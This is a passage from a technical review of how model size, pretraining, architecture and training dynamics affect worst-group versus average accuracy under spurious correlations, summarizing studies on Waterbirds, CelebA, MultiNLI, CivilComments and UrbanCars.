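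Teney and colleagues show how much the choice of models can matter. They refitted the last layer of networks for the tumor-detection dataset Camelyon17, using different random seeds and 1 to 10 epochs of training. For most of the underlying networks, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the familiar ones rose. When they kept only the models trained for 10 epochs and put all the networks in one plot, the points formed a vertical line and the falling trends were no longer visible. They also found a trade-off on Waterbirds across several training methods, each run with ten seeds.

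The shape on Camelyon17 differs from the crescent, though. When Teney and colleagues added models trained to rely on different features, a rising trend appeared next to the falling one. They interpreted this as a peak in accuracy on shifted data followed by a decline. Such a decline affects the models with the best accuracy on familiar data, which are the ones people choose, whereas in the crescent those models lie on the rising part. Both studies indicate that the relation can change direction, but their results support opposite advice about choosing those models.

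Incomplete training can also have the opposite effect. In Sanyal and colleagues' colored-digit experiment with noisy labels, the trend was downward for networks that had memorized the wrong labels and upward for networks whose training stopped earlier.

### Later evidence

*ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods that predict how well models will do on shifted data without using its labels. The methods failed on subpopulations defined by an attribute with a strong spurious correlation. They worked on PACS when each subpopulation was a single class, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 across five methods, where 1 is a perfect ranking. This matches the contrast Liang and colleagues found between their two sets of datasets, but it does not test the shape of the relation between majority and minority accuracy.

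Salaudeen and colleagues searched for test examples with a falling trend, and their results offer some support from medicine. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an account from the laboratory where they did the work, reports that chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged heart or central chest. These are recognizable groups of patients, which makes the result more useful than a falling trend on an arbitrary set of images. But because the researchers were searching for a falling trend, finding one is not evidence for a crescent.

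*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) challenges the idea that one curve fits all models. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for a new image, whereas the networks of Liang and colleagues learn only to tell the classes apart. On two datasets where the shifted images show new subtypes of familiar classes, generative classifiers were more accurate on the shifted images than ordinary networks with the same accuracy on the familiar subtypes. The advantage was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17. Neither dataset has a designed spurious attribute, so the result does not directly contradict the crescent. But it shows that a different kind of model can depart from a trend that ordinary networks share, and all 500 models of Liang and colleagues were convolutional networks from two families.

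## Architecture, pretraining data and model size

A scatter plot of many models mixes differences in size, architecture and pretraining, so measuring the effect of each on worst-group and average accuracy requires comparisons that change only one at a time. Better pretraining usually raises worst-group accuracy and, where researchers report it, average accuracy too. Using a larger model may raise both or only the average, depending mainly on the training method and on whether the larger model has better pretrained features.

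### Size when every group has equal weight

The main evidence that increasing model size can hurt worst-group accuracy comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. As their models grew, average accuracy rose and worst-group accuracy fell. They got this result with a reweighted loss, not standard training, dividing the loss on each example by its group's share of the training set so that all groups counted equally. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land therefore counts 62 times as much as each landbird on land.

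The CelebA models were ResNet-10s, small 10-layer networks, trained at widths from 1 to 96. The width sets the number of channels in each layer. The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers fitted to between 1 and 10,000 features, each a random mixture of the features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. A large model here is one that fits every training example.

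| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per group, best small model | 74.4 | 73.4 |
| Equal weight per group, large models | below 40 | at most 57.6 |
| Standard training, any size | below 50 | about 56 |

The best small models were the narrowest CelebA network and a Waterbirds classifier with 90 features. Neither could fit all its training data. The CelebA network misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group, and the Waterbirds classifier misclassified 17.7% in its worst group.

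The last row, which bears on the accuracy-on-the-line claim, shows that increasing model size under standard training raised average accuracy to 95.4% on CelebA and 95.8% on Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy stayed near or below the 50% of random guessing. Worst-group accuracy was already poor in the smallest models, so size did no clear harm under standard training, but large models lost the benefit of reweighting.

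### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues explain this loss by how large models fit their training data. A small model cannot fit every example, so if it relies on the background, it gets the heavily weighted minority examples wrong and has a high training loss. It therefore has to learn to recognize the bird. A large model can reach zero training error using either the background or the bird, because it can memorize the examples that break the rule it learns. They hypothesize that training favors the rule with fewer exceptions to memorize.

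Their simulation has 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, with 100 core features and 100 spurious ones. The core features are noisy enough that their average points to the wrong label in about 16% of examples, while the average of the spurious features almost never misidentifies the spurious attribute. A model that relies on the core features must therefore memorize about 476 examples, compared with only the 300 minority examples for a model that relies on the spurious features. If the groups were equal in size, the model relying on the spurious features would have to memorize 1,500 examples, more than the one relying on the core features.

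This count is rough, since a real model can combine both kinds of feature, but it fits the simulated results. With 90% of examples in the majority groups, a small model had the best worst-group accuracy, 71.5%, and large models leveled off at about 45%. With balanced groups, large models did better than every small one. Increasing model size also stopped lowering worst-group accuracy when Sagawa and colleagues removed the signal from the spurious features, or made those features noisier than the core features.

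They prove a version of the argument for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. With enough noise features, each training example has a nearly unique noise pattern, so the classifier can memorize an example by putting weight on its pattern without affecting other predictions. Each memorized example adds to the total size of the weights. Among all classifiers that fit the data, training converges to the one with the smallest weights for a given margin. If w is the list of weights, n the number of training examples, n_min the number in the minority groups and σ² the size of the noise, then

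some classifier using only the spurious feature has ‖w‖² ≤ a + b × n_min / σ²

every classifier using only the core feature has ‖w‖² ≥ c × n / σ²

where a, b and c are constants. When the minority groups are small enough, the classifier that uses the spurious feature has smaller weights. The theorem states that its worst-group accuracy is then at most one third, while a reweighted classifier without noise features exceeds 75% in a similar setting with unlimited data.

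In this linear setting, a model that can fit all the data converges to the same solution with or without reweighting, which explains why large reweighted models perform about the same as those trained the standard way. The proof requires that at most one example in 2,001 belong to a minority group, a much more extreme imbalance than in the benchmarks, such as Waterbirds, where the figure is one in 20. The proof supports this explanation but does not predict how large the effect will be on real data.

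Two further experiments suggest that the problem is fitting the exceptions rather than size itself. With a strong penalty on large weights, big models stopped fitting every training example, and their worst-group accuracy rose while their average accuracy fell somewhat. With this penalty, larger models did better than smaller ones on Waterbirds, but a small model was still the best on CelebA.

In the other experiment, Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. On this balanced data, larger models had higher average and worst-group accuracy. A large network reached 88.9% on average and 84.9% on the worst group, compared with 88.7% and 74.4% for the best small network trained with reweighting on all the data. Across model sizes, worst-group accuracy fell as average accuracy rose under reweighting, and stayed poor under standard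 training.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that standard training in regression involves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss. Some reliance can therefore improve performance on data like the training data, as in the two-feature example.

### Larger pretrained models

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested standard training on a wider range of networks. They varied the depth and width of ResNets and BERT models, the depth of VGG networks (an older convolutional design) and the width of MobileNets. Some networks started from pretrained weights and others from random weights. They trained each network until it fit the training data almost completely and averaged group errors over the last ten epochs.

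With pretraining, worst-group accuracy rose steadily with model size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made little difference on CelebA. A pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error on Waterbirds than a ResNet-18. Without pretraining, size had almost no effect on any of the datasets. Increasing size did not lower worst-group accuracy in any of these settings.

The Waterbirds gains start from a low baseline. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% for standard training, compared with 72.6% for Liu and colleagues, who tuned for the worst group. The results from Pham and colleagues show that larger pretrained models improve on smaller ones that perform poorly, but not that size alone gives good worst-group accuracy.

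LaBonte and colleagues found that the effect of model size also depends on class balancing. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network, with 3.4 to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT with 4.4 to 109 million. With a suitable form of balancing, the largest gains in worst-group accuracy from increasing model size were 12 points when models fit all the training data and 40 points when they did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew, with the most severe decline on CivilComments.

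The best way to balance the labels depends on which classes contain the small groups. Removing landbirds until both labels are equally common leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Removing non-blond people from CelebA keeps every blond man and raises blond men's share of the data. MultiNLI's labels are already balanced, and larger BERT models did much better on its worst group.

LaBonte and colleagues also report that average accuracy rises with model size whether or not they balance the classes. But their plots show accuracy on the training data, which is weak evidence about average accuracy on new data.

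### Why the effect of size differs

| Study | Training | Models | Worst-group accuracy as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | equal weight per group | small network, or fixed features | falls |
| Sagawa and colleagues | groups cut to equal size | same | rises |
| Pham and colleagues | standard | pretrained | rises on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, flat on CelebA |
| Pham and colleagues | standard | random start | flat |
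| LaBonte and colleagues | suitable class balancing | pretrained | generally rises |
| LaBonte and colleagues | unbalanced or unsuitable balancing | pretrained | flat or falls, except on MultiNLI |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the training loss. LaBonte and colleagues describe the 2020 result as a decline in worst-group accuracy under standard training, but the decline appeared only with reweighting. Pham and colleagues repeated the 2020 set-ups with standard training and also found no decline. On Waterbirds, their worst-group error stayed around 50% once the classifier had more than 1,000 features.

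The experiments also differ in what a larger model adds. The 10,000 random features on Waterbirds are all computed from the same ResNet-18 output, so they give the classifier more room to memorize but no new information about the bird. A pretrained ResNet-152 is larger than a pretrained ResNet-18 and also has better features. In the two-feature model, better features correspond to a lower noise s, which tends to raise both worst-group and average accuracy. The flat results from random starting weights support this reading, since those networks were larger but had no pretraining to improve their features.

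The range of model sizes also matters. In the 2020 experiments, the decline occurs as models go from being too small to fit the training data to being large enough to fit it. Pham and colleagues trained their networks to nearly 100% training accuracy, so most of their comparisons involve models past the point where reweighting would lose its effect.

Findings still conflict on whether larger pretrained networks do better on Waterbirds. Pham and colleagues found that they do under standard training, whereas LaBonte and colleagues found that, without balancing, performance stayed flat or fell as models grew. The studies used different optimizers and settings, and LaBonte and colleagues tested mainly a newer architecture. When they repeated the ResNet experiments with their own settings, balancing made the Waterbirds trend much more favorable. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size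 but did not change the trend.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Differences between architectures are hard to separate from differences in pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues discuss a 2022 result by Ghosal and colleagues, in which a vision transformer reached 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and transformers did better than popular convolutional networks. That transformer was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images that some papers call ImageNet-22K. Izmailov and colleagues gave a convolutional network, ConvNeXt Large, similar pretraining and reached 88.9%. The 0.4-point difference is well within chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Across their 78 networks, they saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks.

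Yang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT-B vision transformer from matching starting points. The table gives their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in percent. Standard training has two columns because they chose the settings and stopping point either by accuracy on the worst group or by accuracy on the worst label, which requires no group labels. The last column gives the result after last-layer retraining with group labels.

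| Network | Pretraining | Standard, chosen by group | Standard, chosen by label | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.5 | 67.0 | 90.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K labels | 74.5 | 74.5 | 90.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, DINO | 72.9 | 72.9 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, SimCLR | 70.1 | 70.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Barlow Twins | 67.3 | 67.3 | 88.3 |
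| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 51.2 | 49.4 | 80.4 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K labels | 69.9 | 69.9 | 87.2 |
| ViT-B | SWAG hashtags | 82.7 | 82.7 | 87.5 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, DINO | 63.9 | 63.9 | 90.2 |
| ViT-B | LAION-2B captions (CLIP) | 39.6 | 45.2 | 75.5 |
| ViT-B | OpenAI captions (CLIP) | 40.4 | 26.5 | 78.2 |

Neither ResNets nor transformers are more robust in general. With the same pretraining, the ResNet did better than the transformer under standard training, by 25 points after pretraining on ImageNet labels but only 5 points after ImageNet-21K. A transformer therefore seems to need more pretraining data to do equally well here. On NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied surroundings, the transformers tended to do better.

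### Pretraining methods and datasets

DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins are self-supervised methods, which train a network without labels to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image. On Waterbirds, the self-supervised ResNets came within about 10 points of the ResNet pretrained on ImageNet labels. All three did at least as well as that ResNet when Yang and colleagues chose the settings by worst-label accuracy. Choosing the settings by group instead of by label changed the supervised ResNet's result by 9.5 points, more than most of the differences between pretraining methods.

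Izmailov and colleagues ran a similar test on four image datasets and added a ResNet-50 with random starting weights. Supervised pretraining gave the best results overall, with self-supervised methods close behind. The randomly initialized network was not competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite images, but the gap was much smaller on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds.

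The vision transformer's worst-group accuracy rose with more pretraining data, from 51.2% after pretraining on ImageNet's 1.2 million images to 69.9% with ImageNet-21K and 82.7% with SWAG, a set of 3.6 billion Instagram photographs with hashtags as labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining dataset matters more than the architecture or the pretraining method.

Large pretraining datasets do not guarantee high worst-group accuracy, though. The two CLIP models, which learned to match images to their captions, were pretrained on 400 million and 2.3 billion image-text pairs and scored lowest of all. The ResNet gained 7.5 points from pretraining on ImageNet-21K under one way of choosing settings and lost 2 under the other. Yang and colleagues do not list average accuracy for these models, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the average also rose.

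Last-layer retraining reduces the differences between starting points. Accuracy ranges from 39.6% to 82.7% after standard training with settings chosen by group accuracy, but from 75.5% to 90.2% after retraining. The DINO transformer gains 26 points and ties for first place. Much of the difference therefore comes from how strongly the fine-tuned networks rely on the background, and less from whether they can recognize the bird.

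For text, Izmailov and colleagues report both accuracies. They fine-tuned BERT-Base on MultiNLI from three starting points, with these results in percent:

| Starting point | Average | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 59.1 | 26.0 | 45.4 |
| Wikipedia in many languages | 80.5 | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| English Wikipedia and books | 82.3 | 66.1 | 73.8 |

Pretraining on English text raised average accuracy by 23 points and worst-group accuracy by 40. Stronger pretraining was also associated with features in which the shortcut, a negation word in the second sentence, was harder for a linear classifier to detect. Izmailov and colleagues trained such a classifier on each network's features. Its worst-group accuracy was 94.9% for the randomly initialized BERT, 83.6% for the BERT pretrained on English and 68.3% for DeBERTa-Large, the best of their models on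 the task itself.

More pretraining text did not help on CivilComments. Yang and colleagues chose settings by worst-label accuracy and measured a worst-group accuracy of 65.6% for BERT and 61.0% for RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on much more text. DistilBERT, a version of BERT with 40% fewer parameters, reached 51.8%. GPT-2, which was pretrained to predict the next word of web pages, reached 14.7%, and refitting its last layer raised this to 51.7%. All these models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current large language models.

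### Features before any training on the benchmark

Izmailov and colleagues also kept the features of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 fixed and fitted only a last layer on group-balanced Waterbirds validation images. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. Fine-tuning the network on the Waterbirds training set before fitting the last layer raised this to 92.9%. Fine-tuning made almost no difference for a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-21K, where worst-group accuracy was 94% without it and 94.3% with it.

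A pretrained network therefore has most of the features needed to tell the birds apart before it is trained on Waterbirds. This is unsurprising for ImageNet-21K, whose classes include many of the same kinds of bird. Standard fine-tuning of the ResNet-50 gave 68.8% worst-group accuracy, 19 points less than a balanced last layer on the unchanged features. The comparison is not quite fair, because the balanced layer used group labels, but it fits the earlier evidence that standard training mainly gives the background too much weight.

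When a larger or newer network improves both worst-group and average accuracy on Waterbirds, much of the gain may come from pretrained features that already recognize birds before fine-tuning. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining.

Results on the other benchmarks depend more on fine-tuning. On CelebA, the best features without fine-tuning gave 88.3% and the best fine-tuned ones gave 92.2%. On MultiNLI, fine-tuning raised the result after last-layer retraining from 37.4% to 73.8% for BERT-Base and from 61.8% to 84.8% for DeBERTa-Large. A general language model's features do not separate entailment from contradiction nearly as well as ImageNet features separate types of birds.

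### Vision-language models without fine-tuning

A newer method, zero-shot classification, uses a pretrained model without training it on the task. A vision-language model converts images and sentences into lists of numbers that it can compare. It classifies a portrait by picking the closest match from a set of descriptions, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". Any shortcut must come from the pretraining data, because the model never learns from CelebA's mix of groups.

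In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models of this kind from 16 families, including CLIP and the later SigLIP. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were pretrained on 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. Besides CelebA, the study uses UrbanCars, in which a model has to tell city cars from country cars. Its creators pasted each car onto a city or country background and added a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The label and the two spurious attributes, background and object, can each be city or country, which makes eight groups.

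The first three rows of the table give rank correlations across all models. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last row gives the mean change, in percentage points, from a smaller to a larger model of the same family with the same training data, image resolution and patch size.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
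|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Change with a larger model | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Across all models, larger ones do better on CelebA's worst group. This advantage disappears in the matched comparisons, which suggests that it comes from other differences, such as newer designs and more training data. The larger models' mean loss of 0.6 points on CelebA in these comparisons is too small to show that size hurts, since each model's worst-group accuracy has a standard error of 2 to 3 points.

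Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars falls on average as models get larger, but not consistently. The 26 comparisons are all pairs within 11 sets of matched models, so many models count more than once. When only the smallest and largest models in each set are compared, accuracy falls in six sets, rises in four and is unchanged in one. It fell in all five sets of SigLIP and SigLIP2 models, by 5 to 32 points. Among the six sets of CLIP and CLIPA models, four improved, one was unchanged and one fell by 46 points. These results show that a larger model can be far worse on the worst group while being better on ImageNet, but they do not support a general rule that larger models are less robust.

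The overall correlations partly depend on the wording of the descriptions. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 standard ImageNet templates instead, the correlation between size and UrbanCars worst-group accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

Size may help less on UrbanCars because larger models apparently improve mostly on images where the background and the object both match the car. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on those images and 0.16 on images where both pointed to the wrong label. More training data apparently helps in both groups, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.54.

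Data quality may matter too. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered web dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two averages cover different model families, so part of the gap may come from architecture or training.

These correlations test the common practice of choosing a model by its general performance. They do not test accuracy on the line for CelebA or UrbanCars, because ImageNet accuracy is not the average accuracy on either benchmark. Choosing a model by ImageNet accuracy works fairly well on CelebA, where the best model reached 89.2% on the worst group without any CelebA training, about the same as group DRO with a fine-tuned ResNet-50. It is unreliable on UrbanCars, where two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1%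 and 83.0% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%.

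## How worst-group accuracy changes during training

Average and worst-group accuracy can change at different times and in different directions within a single training run. Under standard training, average accuracy is high almost from the start, while worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA begins very low and rises later. Under some forms of class balancing, worst-group accuracy peaks early and then falls.

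### Standard training, stopped early and at convergence

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with the standard method, both for a few epochs and until the networks fit nearly every training example. The table shows the results in percent.

| Benchmark | Epochs | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1 | 93.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| | 300 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
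| CelebA | 1 | 94.6 | 14.2 | 25.0 |
| | 50 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 3 | 82.8 | 78.6 | 66.0 |
| | 20 | 82.5 | 99.9 | 65.7 |

After one epoch, the Waterbirds network behaves much like a classifier that uses only the background, which would get 95.0% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. The longer run's worst-group accuracy is 53.3 points higher, but its average accuracy is only 3.5 points higher. This is a gain of 15 worst-group points for each average point, nearly twice the slope of 8.3 that Izmailov and colleagues found across finished networks. The minority groups may also account for most of the increase in the average. If both gained 53 points, they would contribute 2.7 of the 3.5 points.

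On CelebA, average accuracy rises by 0.2 points, about one standard error, while worst-group accuracy rises by 16 points. On MultiNLI, neither changes by more than chance would explain. The shorter MultiNLI run already lasts three epochs, after which BERT gets 79% of the worst group's training examples right, so an earlier rise may not show in the table.

Comparing accuracy on training and test data shows how well the fitted exceptions carry over to new examples. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rises by 93 points on the training images and 53 on the test images. On CelebA, it rises by 86 points in training and 16 in testing, and on MultiNLI it rises by 21 points in training and not at all in testing. These comparisons are rough because the worst group can differ between the two sets. The training figures for the first epoch also probably include predictions made before the network had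 learned much, which would explain why the CelebA network does better on test images than on training images in that epoch.

A network can get a good average without fitting the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on large weights, set to 1,000 times the usual strength on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds. The penalized CelebA network averaged 95.8%, one percentage point more than the converged network, but it correctly classified only 40.4% of the worst group's training images and 37.8% of its test images. On Waterbirds, the penalized network averaged 95.7% but reached only 21.3% on the worst group.

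### Why the shortcut comes first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) mathematically analyzes how a small network changes during training. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label in most examples and contradicts it in a fraction λ of them, the minority group. The remaining numbers are noise.

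Both features begin to grow at a similar relative rate, but the shortcut gets an initial push about √d times as large, since the network can read it from a single number. The weight w on the shortcut then changes at each step by roughly

η × w × (1 − λ − p)

where η is the learning rate and p is the probability that the network gives to the label the shortcut suggests. The last factor is the difference between two forces. Majority examples push the weight up in proportion to (1 − λ)(1 − p), and minority examples pull it down in proportion to λp. As the network becomes confident about the majority examples, their push weakens. The two forces balance when p = 1 − λ, so with 5% minority examples the network would be 95% confident in the shortcut.

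A strong shortcut also slows learning of the core feature, because once the network has learned the shortcut, the majority examples produce little error and so contribute little to learning the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the minority share shrinks fast enough as d grows, majority accuracy approaches 100% and minority accuracy approaches 0%. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the core feature without the shortcut.

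When the minority share stays fixed and is large enough, their simulated networks do learn the core feature later. Some neurons then respond to the core feature and others keep the shortcut, so the network does not forget it. For a simplified version with one neuron, they calculate how long the core feature takes to overtake the shortcut:

time = ln(√γ / c) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

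Here c is the initial strength of the core feature, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Worst-group accuracy stays low for longer when the minority share is smaller. With c = 0.01, the formula gives times of 13 for a minority share of 10%, 18 for 5% and 59 for 1%.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracks the loss on each group and finds a similar pattern. When the shortcut is the stronger signal, the loss on minority examples first rises above its starting value, while the loss on majority examples falls. Progress on majority examples slows from the start, but progress on minority examples can speed up if the shortcut is strong enough.

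LaBonte and Muthukumar's model leaves out pretraining and repeated examples, both of which matter in practice. Its network starts from random weights, whereas a pretrained ResNet-50 already has features that distinguish birds. The model also draws new examples at every step, so its network cannot memorize them and can raise minority accuracy only by learning the core feature. In the 300-epoch Waterbirds run, the network sees the same 56 waterbirds on land 300 times and can memorize them.

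### Signs of memorization

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for the parts of a ResNet-50 that store the minority examples of Waterbirds. The network's training accuracy was 47.8% for landbirds on water and 69.6% for waterbirds on land. Test accuracy was 12 to 13 points lower than training accuracy for both of these groups, but at most 1.4 points lower for the majority groups.

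They then zeroed out up to three of the network's channels, choosing those with the largest weights or the strongest effect on a group's loss. (A channel is a set of weights that detects one pattern across the image.) Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points on the minority groups and by at most 2.2 points on the majority groups, while test accuracy on the minority groups stayed relatively stable. These channels therefore seem to hold details of particular training images, since test accuracy should also have fallen if they had helped to recognize birds in general.

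The 12-point effect is small in absolute terms, at 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. The network got fewer than half of those landbirds right in training, so it had memorized much less than the converged network of Sagawa and colleagues.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) examines networks that have finished training. It alters every training image in the same fixed way and records which predictions change. It treats the images whose predictions change as memorized and uses them to rebalance the data for a second training run. On Waterbirds, rebalancing raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. The images whose predictions changed must therefore overlap considerably with the minority groups, which suggests that the converged network fits many minority images using details that are easy to disturb.

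### Shortcuts that take longer to learn

In Waterbirds, the network learns the background very quickly. To test whether this speed matters, Joshi, Xue and colleagues built a dataset called SpuCoSun (*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, 2023). The label is one of four types of scene, and the shortcut is an object that an image generator added. In 98.5% of the training images, the object's category matches the scene.

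The dataset has two versions that differ only in the objects. In the fast version, each category contains one kind of object, so sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, sports equipment can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball. The network takes longer to learn this more varied shortcut, but still learns it before the scene.

The table compares standard training with two kinds of method that give minority examples more influence. Three methods infer the groups, usually from a network's early behavior, and three use the true group labels. For each kind, the table shows the mean of the three methods, in percent.

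| Training | Fast: worst group | Fast: average | Slow: worst group | Slow: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.9 | 96.7 | 29.3 | 96.0 |
| Inferred groups | 64.7 | 81.1 | 61.3 | 81.7 |
| True groups | 65.0 | 77.6 | 67.7 | 78.3 |

Under standard training, the slower shortcut raises worst-group accuracy by 7.4 points and lowers average accuracy by 0.7 points. The two-feature model predicts this trade-off when networks differ mainly in how much they rely on the shortcut.

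Methods that infer groups match those given true group labels on the version with the faster shortcut, but fall 6 points behind on the version with the slower one. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that an early network gets wrong, loses 7.7 points and SPARE loses 4.1, while the third method, EIIL, gains 1.5.

A network's early mistakes identify minority examples well only if the network relies almost entirely on the shortcut at that stage. After one epoch, Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network misclassified 93% of the training images in its worst group, so its mistakes included nearly the whole group. When a network learns the shortcut more slowly, it also uses the core feature early in training and classifies some minority examples correctly. Joshi and colleagues found that group-inference methods then assign a large fraction of minority examples to the majority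 groups.

### The late collapse under class balancing

Methods based on early mistakes also assume that worst-group accuracy rises during training. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) found that it fell on CivilComments under class-balanced resampling, which draws each label equally often. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent and uses the four-group version of CivilComments. The early-stopped results come from previous papers, which used group labels to choose the settings and the stopping point.

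| Benchmark | Unbalanced, full length | Resampled, full length | Resampled, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.4 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| CelebA | 44.1 | 66.3 | 76.8 |
| CivilComments | 63.8 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

On CivilComments, the full-length run ends 19 points below the early-stopped result and no better than training without balancing. On CelebA, the drop is about 10 points, and resampling still ends well above training without balancing. Different settings may explain part of both drops, and the early-stopped CelebA result has a standard deviation of 7.7 points across runs.

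LaBonte and colleagues (2024) tracked worst-group accuracy during training and traced its decline to the balancing method. They fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-V2 on the images and BERT on the comments. Both resampling and reweighting, which multiplies the loss on the rarer label, made worst-group accuracy collapse late in training on CelebA and CivilComments. On CelebA, they trained for about three times as many updates as in 2023, and worst-group accuracy fell further. It also collapsed on CelebA with a ResNet and a Swin Transformer.

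Some researchers believe the network overfits the minority group within the rarer class, which in CelebA is blond men. Resampling fills half of each CelebA batch with images of blond people, who make up only 15% of the training images. Over the equivalent of 20 epochs, the network sees each image of a blond man about 67 times and each image of a non-blond person about 12 times. Under reweighting, it sees every image equally often, but each image of a blond person counts 5.7 times as much as one of a non-blond person.

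Repetition cannot fully explain the collapse. In 100 epochs on Waterbirds, resampling draws each waterbird on land about 215 times, yet LaBonte and colleagues report no collapse there. The classes in Waterbirds are more balanced, with 3.3 landbirds per waterbird, compared with 7.8 non-toxic comments per toxic one in CivilComments. The linear theory of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues may explain another part of the difference. In that theory, reweighting stops mattering once a model can fit every training example. If deep networks behave similarly, a long class-balanced run should end up performing like an unbalanced one.

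Balancing the classes by removing data, by contrast, does not repeat any example or give it extra weight. On CelebA, it gave the highest worst-group accuracy of any balancing method, 74.1%. On Waterbirds, where it discards most of the landbirds on water, it lowered worst-group accuracy.

LaBonte and colleagues propose a mixture of the two approaches, which removes only part of the larger class and then resamples what remains. On CivilComments, a ratio of 3 to 1 keeps all 30,515 toxic comments and about 91,500 of the 238,523 non-toxic ones. Each toxic comment then appears three times as often as each remaining non-toxic one, instead of 7.8 times. This ratio worked best on CivilComments, with a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%. On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2 to 1 gave 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for resampling alone, a difference within sampling error. On CelebA, the mixture reduced the collapse but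 was no better than removing data.

On CivilComments, early mistakes can be a poor choice of data for fine-tuning. In the 2023 paper, LaBonte and colleagues selected up to 500 held-out comments and fine-tuned the network's last layer on them. Worst-group accuracy was 65.8% when they chose comments that an early-stopped network had misclassified, and 80.5% when they chose at random, even though the worst group made up 37% of the misclassified comments and only 7% of all held-out comments. After fine-tuning, the network still classified only about 1% of the selected mistakes correctly, so most of them were probably too difficult to learn from without changing the features. Choosing comments on which the early and final networks disagreed gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.1%, no better than choosing at random.

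### What this means for early stopping

The choice of stopping point doesn't cause this problem on the shifts with a linear trend. Miller and colleagues evaluated CIFAR-10 networks after every epoch on the original test set and on CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected version. All the checkpoints lay on the same line as the finished networks, with an R-squared of 0.99. Stopping a run at its highest accuracy on the original test set therefore also gives close to its highest accuracy on CIFAR-10.2.

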